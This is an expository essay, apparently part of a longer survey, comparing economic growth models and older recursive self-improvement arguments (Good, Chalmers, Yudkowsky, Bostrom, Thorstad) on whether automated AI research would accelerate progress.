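Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Only the SAT range lies entirely above one. That range depends on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned the remark into a two-year doubling time by using the usual doubling time for chips.

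The ranges also assume that Jones's equation holds and that counting authors is the right way to measure research. For example, the number of people working on the leading chess programs could grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs, because it starts from a smaller base. Using the narrower count would then give a lower r for the same progress.

### From old estimates to a forecast

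Eth and Davidson base their forecast mainly on these estimates, so their work is not an independent check on them. They give most weight to image recognition because it uses deep learning, as today's language models do. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28 percent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

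Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates to account for two kinds of progress that measures of training efficiency miss. First, developers improve AI systems after the main training, for instance by training them further on particular tasks or giving them tools. Anthropic had informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson infer that r could be up to twice as high. Second, new systems can do things that old ones could not do at all, which they suggest could double r again.

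Applying both adjustments in full would raise the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4, with high uncertainty in both directions. They expect r to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above the level of human researchers.

The adjustments are much less certain than the numbers they multiply. Counting the gains from later training doubles r only if the research effort behind those gains grew no faster than the effort already counted. In a young field, it may well have grown faster. Without the adjustments, the central estimates of r for image recognition, chess and linear programming are 1.4, 0.8 and 1.1, and all three are consistent with either acceleration or slowing.

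### When everything grew at once

These estimates are also hard to apply to automated research because they come from years when research staff, computing power and efficiency all grew together. If better computers produced some of the gains, a method that counts only people overestimates their contribution.

A calculation for image recognition shows how much this could matter. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about 0.92 times a year. Eth and Davidson report that the computing power used to train leading AI systems grew about fourfold a year from 2010, which is two doublings. If people and computing power had equal exponents of 0.5 in producing research, the combined input doubled 1.46 times a year, and r falls to 0.91. If computing power is now fixed and only the AI workforce grows, just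 half of the input responds to better software, and the effective return is 0.46.

The equal split is only an assumption, but under it the most relevant evidence for acceleration becomes evidence for slowing. The chess data do not settle the matter because their input is the number of tests that computers ran, so they do not directly measure what more thinking would achieve with the same number of tests.

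Eth and Davidson raise this objection themselves and answer that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If new algorithms let a laptop train a system the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the calculation above, if the computing power needed for an experiment fell as fast as that needed to run an AI researcher, r would return to 0.91, though not to 1.45. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to design better experiments and to learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Eth and Davidson accept that improving more capable systems may require larger experiments, which would offset some of the reduction in computing power.

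### Are efficiency gains the same as more researchers?

The step L = C × A treats every gain in efficiency as an increase in the number of researchers. However, the image-recognition data measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running have become more efficient at similar rates. In OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, the computing power needed halved every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. Developers can also use more efficient training to build a larger and more capable system instead of running more copies of the old one.

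Eth and Davidson choose a unit of software that lets them compare better researchers with more researchers. An improvement in capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises the research output of AI as much as doubling the number of copies would. Once AI does all the research, this makes L = C × A true by definition. But the historical data are not in that unit, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that its meaning is "murkier" before full automation.

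Whether research accelerates can depend on how measured efficiency converts into research labour. Suppose L = C × A^m, where m is the percentage by which AI research labour rises when measured efficiency rises by one percent. Acceleration then requires m × λ to exceed β, which means r must exceed 1/m. If a doubling of measured efficiency gives only 1.5 times as much research labour, m is 0.58 and r must exceed 1.7. If it gives three times as much because the systems also become better researchers, r only has to exceed 0.63. The central estimate for image recognition falls between these two thresholds.

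*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the basic model a "labour explosion" because its AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. The essay regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that helped more than adding researchers. This is a good argument that the model leaves out a source of acceleration, but it does not address the possibility that historical estimates of r are too high.

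Jones's equation might also be the wrong description of AI research. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by noting that AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both grown roughly exponentially, which is consistent with the equation. But the same pattern would appear if efficiency had improved for other reasons while the field happened to expand. In chess, Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between research input and progress. But people may have run more tests because Stockfish was improving, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to separate this from the effect of the tests. Eth and Davidson consider the equation substantially more plausible than the main alternatives, but they list it among the assumptions that could overturn their analysis if wrong.

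## Feedback between AI research, chips and the wider economy

A software explosion would run on chips that already exist. Over several years, AI could also help to design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for both. All of this would add computing power, which could run more AI researchers and speed up AI research further. This feedback might sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not.

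### Three loops and three explosions

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms and better ways to use existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the chips and the factories. Each type of explosion needs a different set of loops:

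| Explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% |

The probabilities are rough judgements. They apply once AI does the work in question, and they don't account for regulation or anything else people might do to slow it down.

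The differences come from r, the return to research. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put r at about 1, possibly slightly higher. For chip technology, they start from an estimate of 5 that counts every input to chip research. They reduce it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs. They then double it to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and cut it to about 4, because the easiest discoveries come first. They lower it again because some experts think today's chip designs are close to physical limits. The doubling is the least certain step. Without it, the same one-third cut would leave r at 2, so the case for r exceeding 1 is still stronger for chip technology than for software.

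The argument about chip production is mostly about robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill test whether a combination of loops accelerates by adding up the loops' values of r and checking whether the total exceeds one. But the values are likely to be high or low together. If extra computing power did not make AI more intelligent, both chip loops would weaken, and if extra intelligence did not help with research, all three loops would. Very fast acceleration and no acceleration at all are therefore both more likely than if the loops were independent.

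### How two weak loops can make a strong one

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalize this rule. They model an "innovation network", in which progress in one research sector raises the productivity of research in others. AI does some share of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The economy can reinvest its output in computing power, which runs more AI workers in every sector.

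Two sectors are enough to show how this works. Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chips, and the budget for chips is fixed. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so the workforce grows at the sum of their growth rates. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chips, the links between them are:

| Growth supported in | By one point of software growth | By one point of growth in chip performance |
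|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chip performance | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If only software improves, 10 percent growth enlarges the workforce by 10 percent, which supports 6 percent growth in software, then 3.6 percent, and so on towards zero. If only chips improve, growth falls from 10 percent to 7 percent and then 4.9 percent. If both improve, with software growing at 6 percent and chips at 7 percent, the workforce grows by 13 percent, which supports growth of 7.8 percent in software and 9.1 percent in chips. Both growth rates rise by a factor of 1.3 in this round and in every later one.

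Any other starting rates would soon settle into the same proportion of six to seven, after which each round would multiply them by 1.3. This multiplier is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Growth in the model is explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds one, and fades without outside help if it is below one.

Here the eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.7, because both fields use the same pool of researchers and benefit equally when it grows. The eigenvalue no longer equals this sum if the links are uneven, as they might be if better software did less for chip designers than for programmers. If the 0.7 in the bottom left of the table were 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 1.08. At 0.2 it would be exactly one, and at zero it would fall to 0.7. Growth can therefore fail to explode, even with the same values of r, if one sector helps the other too little.

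### How much automation an explosion needs

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate the full model with data on past research. They find that long-run economic growth doubles if AI takes over 8 percent of tasks in every sector, and becomes explosive once that share reaches 13 percent. Such a small increase in the share matters so much because feedback compounds. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total effect is twice the initial one, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on comes to 2. If each leads to another nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the initial effect.

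A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is so low. The number of AI workers is software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times dollars spent on chips. If spending on chips is a fixed share of output, the growth rate of AI labour is

growth of software + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of output.

For the returns to research, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, provides estimates of 1.25 for software and 5 for chips, and Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy is 0.32. With labour's exponent in production at 0.7, and machines accumulating in step with output, one percent more AI labour would lead to the following growth in AI labour if AI did every task in a sector:

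| Sector | Growth in AI labour from one percent more AI labour |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 |
| Software research | 1.25 |
| Production of goods | 1 |
| Research in the rest of the economy | 0.32/0.7 = 0.46 |
| Total | 7.7 |

If AI does only a share f of the tasks in each sector, the total is 7.7 × f, which exceeds one when f is above 13 percent. The exact match with the published threshold is partly luck. In the full model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in goods production, compared with only five times as much in this version.

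In the simplified version, the threshold also depends heavily on chips. If r for chip research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would double to 27 percent. If AI worked only on software research, it would have to do 80 percent of the tasks there, and no amount of automation would be enough if r for software were below 1.

Automating a few tasks in the other three sectors would substantially lower the threshold for software. If AI did 5 percent of the tasks in those sectors, they would contribute 0.32 to the total, mostly through chips. Fully automated software research would then need an r above 0.68 rather than above one, and most estimates for software exceed 0.68. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate this combination, calibrated to trends in AI progress, and find that growth becomes infinite within six years. They also warn that just above the threshold, growth can take many decades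 to become infinite.

All these results depend on combining tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, which prevents slow human tasks from holding back the rest. If sigma is instead 0.5, and AI does 13 percent of tasks, initially no better than people do, then one percent more AI labour raises output by 0.13 percent. If AI labour on each of its tasks then grows tenfold while human labour on each of the others stays the same, the effect shrinks to 0.015 percent. To restore the original effect, AI would have to do 60 percent of all tasks, and after another tenfold increase, 94 percent.

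Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that explosive growth remains possible if automation spreads fast enough to offset them, but in the example above that means automating most of the economy. The history of automation also counts against the 13 percent figure. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates, machines had taken over about four fifths of tasks in American private business by 2023. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, capital's share of income would have risen to match, but it is still less than half. So 13 percent is better read as the level of automation at which feedback could start to become self-sustaining than as the level that would keep it going.

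### Earlier models of the whole process

The 2026 model takes the automated share of tasks as given, whereas Davidson's 2023 model calculates how that share would grow. It measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and dollars spent. As effective compute rises, AI can do more tasks, including tasks in software and chip research, which speeds up progress.

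Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Getting there would take about 12 years with human investment alone, or five with the help of AI. Davidson then ran the model many times with varied assumptions. The median was about three years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and another tenth over 12.5. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043.

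The inputs have since grown much faster than Davidson assumed. He expected that once investors recognised the potential of AI, world spending on chips would double about every three years, and that performance per dollar would at first double at a similar pace. Together these imply that new computing power would double about every 18 months. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. For software, Davidson deliberately chose a slow doubling time of two and a half years. A later estimate is that the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has doubled in under eight months. He noted at the time that faster software progress would bring the date forward by two to five years. With these faster inputs, the model would give a date earlier than 2043,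 but the date depends just as much on the size of the gap, which is still a guess.

Davidson also set the pace of human investment by assumption. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, an imaginary planner chooses it instead, dividing the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's consumption over time. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, which the planner can invest again. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each step of automation needs. The model includes limits on energy and extra costs for expanding chips and other capital quickly. It leaves out data as an input to AI, as well as any productivity growth that does not come from AI.

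The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* drew attention to the model's default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. The model's planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI could do their work.

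As a forecast, GATE's default scenario has already failed at its first step, because nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025 and the growth projected for 2027 depended on that investment. The shortfall doesn't show that the planner was wrong about what would pay off, since real investors don't know how much computing power full automation would take and can't capture all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and either one reduces investment.

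### When factories take years

Better software can spread within days, but a chip factory takes years to build, and a data centre's power supply can too. Many critics therefore doubt that chips and economic growth could contribute to anything as fast as an explosion.

Delays affect the speed of an explosion much more than the conditions for one. In the two-sector example, suppose software responds within months, while each improvement in chips takes three years to reach the data centres. The software loop runs many times between chip generations, so a one percent improvement in chips ends up enlarging the AI workforce by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 percent. The larger workforce then improves the next generation of chips by 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 percent. Growth rates therefore rise by a factor of 1.75 every three years, and it takes about 12 years for growth to go from 10 percent a year to 100 percent. If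 chip improvements took one year to reach the data centres, it would take about four years.

When software's own r is below one, the factor exceeds one if the numbers used in place of 0.6 and 0.7 add up to more than one, which is the same condition as before. With a fixed delay, however, growth keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date, so the explosion is Type I rather than Type II. The objection therefore does not change the threshold for acceleration, but it undermines dates such as "within six years" unless the delays are short. If software's r is above one, the objection is much weaker, because software can accelerate without new factories.

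Other constraints could add to the delay. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this would not hold for the enormous workforces AI could supply, because research has to be divided into separate tasks and put back together. It concludes that automated research would probably still produce an explosion, but perhaps a later one.

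Growth in Davidson's model is also limited because some tasks need machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about 100-fold. On these numbers, chip designs could improve rapidly long before the rest of the economy caught up, although the new chips would still have to be manufactured. A sixfold rise would still allow almost 19 years of output growth at 10 percent a year.

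The rapid build-up of chips since 2022 shows that the industry can expand faster than Davidson expected, but it is poor evidence that the economic loop is already strong. Investors have paid for it mainly by moving money into AI from other uses, and the share of world output that goes to AI cannot rise indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit computing power. Once AI's share of output stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output, which Davidson put at about 3 percent a year without AI. To keep computing power growing at the same pace, AI would by then need to be raising output or improving chips fast enough to replace the growth that came from its rising share.

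## Recursive self-improvement accounts compared with growth models

Growth models start with an economy or a field of research and work out what happens when AI does some of the work. The older accounts of recursive self-improvement start with one machine that is good at designing machines. Their arguments are mostly verbal, and some imply a far more sudden change than most economists expect. Much of the disagreement is about lambda and beta, the exponents in Jones's research equation, and the rest is about things the equation does not describe.

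### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human builders did. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

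The first round is plausible, because if people managed to build the machine, a designer far better than any of them should be able to improve on it. But an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one at least as attainable, a premise Good does not state. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 percent more intelligent than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good claims, but none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

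Good comes closest to stating the missing premise in a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if such a machine was possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. Good (1962) had put the extra cost even lower, suggesting that a "small percentage" more would take a machine from the level of a baby to that of "the baby Newton and better". These figures are guesses about one step up from ordinary human ability, and even if they are right, later steps might cost far more.

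### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the missing premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that people will create AI at the level of an average human within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within further decades. By superintelligence he means AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", where a defeater could be a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

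The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

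If every generation takes the same time, proportionality gives a growth exponent p of 1. Intelligence then grows by a steady percentage, so in Chalmers's argument AI can reach superintelligence without self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration comes from a separate argument about speed, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI designers need two years of subjective time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, p is 2. In Jones's equation, this requires a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and research never gets harder.

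Chalmers warns that the proportionality thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10 percent each time, but their logarithms, 2, 2.04 and 2.08, rise by ever smaller percentages. He therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires some capacity, such as programming ability, for which every increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. It also requires that capacities people care about rise along with this one. In growth models, software efficiency serves as the first capacity, but whether improving it also improves others, such as the ability to develop medicines, is a separate question.

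Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose ability to design things differed relatively little from the average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also doubts that Turing's computers could design anything. If they couldn't, the example doesn't show that better designers create better designers. These objections defeat the example, but the thesis could still be true. Estimates of r, the return to research, are a more direct test of it.

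### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about self-improving AI on a blog in 2008, and their exchange later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky distinguished four ways in which progress can build on itself. In a cascade, one development opens the way to others. In a cycle, the same cascade repeats, as when each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. An insight is knowledge that makes many problems easier at once, as calculus did. Recursion happens when a system improves itself, as when an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with.

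Jones's equation can represent cascades, cycles and recursion, but not a single great insight, because A grows smoothly. The factor A^(1−β) represents the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, which is roughly a cascade. A cycle with the same percentage gain each time corresponds to p = 1, where p is the exponent on A. Recursion replaces a fixed number of researchers with L = C × A, where AI does the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. This adds λ to p.

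Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, narrows the question to "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking a mind gains by spending its thinking on better algorithms or more hardware. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released later, by decaying fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

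Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. With logarithmic returns, for example, 1,000 units of work might produce ln(1,000) = 6.91 units of improvement. Reinvesting those produces ln(1,006.91), still 6.91 to two decimal places. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the economy as it takes over more of the world's thinking. If k is far above one even for quick improvements, such as better code or more servers, a single system could get far ahead before anyone had built a new chip factory.

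The number of neutrons in a reactor with a constant k above one grows exponentially, which corresponds to a p of one however large k is, so a k above one does not imply a p above one. The closest equivalent of k in the growth models is r, which multiplies growth rates from one round of automated research to the next as k multiplies neutrons. But progress does not necessarily stop when r is below one. At an r of 0.7, the basic model gives a 32-fold gain in ten months, which is too large to call a fizzle.

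### Recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a rule much like a production function, under which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort put into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, turns this into an equation. Once the system does nearly all the work on itself, its optimisation power is simply its intelligence, I, so

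dI/dt = c × I / R(I),

where c is a constant and R(I) is the recalcitrance at that level of intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls as 1/I, the right side becomes cI², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If it rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. All three are examples of Hoffman's general form, dI/dt = cI^p.

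In Bostrom's numerical example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nearly all of the thousandfold growth therefore comes in the last month.

To find lambda and beta in Bostrom's rule, let intelligence be software efficiency, A, and let AI do all the research. The effort is then C × A. Dividing it by the growth in A from Jones's equation gives

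R = (C × A) / (δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)) = (1/δ) × C^(1−λ) × A^(β−λ).

Recalcitrance falls as A grows if lambda exceeds beta, which is the familiar condition that r exceeds one. Bostrom's single quantity thus combines two obstacles, the growing difficulty of research and the duplication of work among a growing number of researchers. When lambda is 1, the translation is:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | p | r | Progress |
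|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 0 | 0.5 | The same amount each year |
| Rises more slowly than intelligence | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Larger amounts each year, but a falling growth rate |
| Stays constant | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| Falls | Above 1 | Above 1 | Infinite in finite time |

Bloom and colleagues' work gives an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy, which is lower than the value in the top row. At 0.32, even the absolute gains would shrink from year to year.

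Recalcitrance can fall while ideas get harder to find. If r is 1.2, the second doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much work as the first, which economists would describe as ideas getting harder to find. But the second doubling, from two units to four, adds twice as many units as the first, so recalcitrance, the work per unit, falls by 11 percent.

This difference in units also affects the use of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom suggests it in a footnote as an example of falling recalcitrance. Hoffman replies that the example is ambiguous because the industry seems to have put increasing resources into chips. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the work per doubling rose 18-fold while density rose about two-million-fold. The work per extra unit of density therefore fell more than 100,000-fold. That would be falling recalcitrance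 in Bostrom's sense only if intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors.

### What the equations leave out

Bostrom's I can stand for the intelligence of one system, whereas A in a growth model usually stands for the knowledge of a whole field, which every laboratory uses and adds to. An equation with p above one could therefore describe either a single AI system outpacing the rest of the world or an entire industry accelerating. Hoffman points out that a lone system gains a decisive lead only if it improves faster by working on itself than by trading with everybody else.

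Growth models also measure research labour as a quantity, so an AI system that does the work of ten people counts as ten researchers. This assumes that enough ordinary researchers could always replace a better one. But a thousand average chess players voting on each move might still lose to a grandmaster, and if some discoveries are like that, a headcount cannot measure the value of greater intelligence. Yudkowsky makes the related complaint that Hanson's early model of an economy with machine workers contains no agent smarter than existing people, and so cannot show what such an agent would invent.

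There is also a dispute about whether copies of one AI system are worth as much as different people. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson wrote with a philosophical collaborator, treats the number of AI researchers as proportional to effective compute. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that human researchers differ in their ideas and training, while copies are identical. Davidson's co-author answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader replied that copies would still share the same blind spots, so a large company of copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". In Jones's equation, shared blind spots would mean a lower lambda, which would slow the acceleration even if r stayed above one.

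A smooth curve describes progress well when it consists of thousands of small improvements. But if a few sudden insights produce most of the gains, A moves in jumps, and its past growth is a poor guide to the size or date of the next jump. Thorstad accepts that one or more sharp jumps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but thinks that this possibility alone gives little reason to expect it.

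### Can past growth predict self-improving AI?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about method as much as about AI. Hanson wanted to forecast with abstractions that economists had already tested on past growth, such as capital, labour and innovation. He objected that nobody had checked new concepts like recursion against data, even if they might seem to fit an imagined future. As a historical parallel, he cited people who had used their own tools to make better tools, including the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

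Yudkowsky sketches the position he believes follows from this, though he adds that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair summary. On this view, the world has long been full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, its economy has grown roughly exponentially, and there is no reason to expect silicon to behave differently from brains. One AI system in an economy of more than seven billion people would therefore contribute only a tiny amount to progress.

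Yudkowsky replies that human brains stayed the same throughout this period. Farming, science and computers made people richer, but people could not buy larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms of thought. An AI system could make all these improvements to itself. He also cites the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships observed under one policy may change when the policy does.

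Yudkowsky takes his positive evidence from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also an uncertain guide to engineering, since engineers may find some things hard that evolution found easy.

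Economists have since adopted part of each position. Eth and Davidson use an equation that others had tested on past research, as Hanson would want, but they let the research workforce grow with its own output, which is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky said was missing from history. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to their estimates of lambda and beta, which come from research by people. It is a good reason to be less certain, but it doesn't provide better estimates. AI researchers might find ideas that people would miss, or they might duplicate each other's work more than people do.

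### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he argues that there is no good reason to expect its growth to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers the claim that it will extraordinary and says it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

One reply is to defend a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak from a strong version of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes within a short time. These replies may be enough to justify concern, but anyone who makes them concedes that the strong version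 needs more support.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He says that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the AI workforce also compounds. If lambda is 1 and r is 1.2, ten doublings of software efficiency make each researcher about 320 times less productive, measured by the growth rate they can achieve. The workforce grows 1,024-fold, so software grows about three times as fast as it did originally. If r is 0.8, productivity falls almost 5,800-fold and growth slows to less than a fifth of its original rate. Harder ideas therefore keep growth from accelerating only if r is below one or falls below it along the way, and nobody has data on r across so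 many doublings of automated research.

Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits mainly concern how long growth could last. If nine tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous, the whole computation runs only ten times as fast. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Both facts suggest that an acceleration would end, but not that it would end near human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

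Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

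This is partly because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score ratio of ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating can be an exponential rise in that ratio. But the objection still matters if exponentially better software makes each AI researcher only linearly better. Acceleration would then have to come mostly from running more copies, as it does in the basic model of automated research. Thorstad's evidence therefore weakens Good's and Chalmers's arguments, which depend on better minds, more than it weakens a model in which the number of researchers grows.

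### Where the predictions differ

If people's past research is a good guide to automated research, the values of lambda and beta estimated before automation should still fit afterwards. Progress might speed up enormously, but by about as much as we would expect from the larger workforce. If Yudkowsky is right that reinvestment in the mind itself changes the process, growth should depart from those predictions once AI systems begin to redesign how they think. Researchers could look for such a departure by tracking software efficiency and research inputs separately, as Erdil and colleagues did for chess.

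The two approaches also differ on how much warning there would be in the wider economy. Feedback through chips and goods production needs factories, electricity and investment, which should show up in economic data. Hoffman notes that self-improvement might need few outside inputs, which would make its early stages hard to detect. The first signs might then appear only inside a laboratory, as faster progress on the same chips.

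A laboratory could test whether quantity can substitute for quality by giving the same research problems to one new AI system and to as many copies of an older system as the same computing power could run. If the copies usually did as well, headcount would be a reasonable measure of research labour. If the new system kept solving problems that no number of the older copies could solve, growth models would be underestimating the value of greater intelligence.

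## Do AI systems gain advantages that people with tools do not?

People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, mostly without anything like an explosion. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in 2008, Hanson wrote that he did not see AIs having "more cumulative advantage than human tool teams". In such a team, people's tools improve, perhaps through the team's own work, but a human mind remains a necessary input. If Hanson is right, the history of these teams is a good guide to self-improving AI; otherwise, the feedback must change in some way when people are no longer part of it.

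### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a loop in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and the links are strong, all the tools in it can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thinks such bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

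He then asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, to keep the main improvements to itself, and to give each new version to its own toolmakers, who will build the next. It will stop only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

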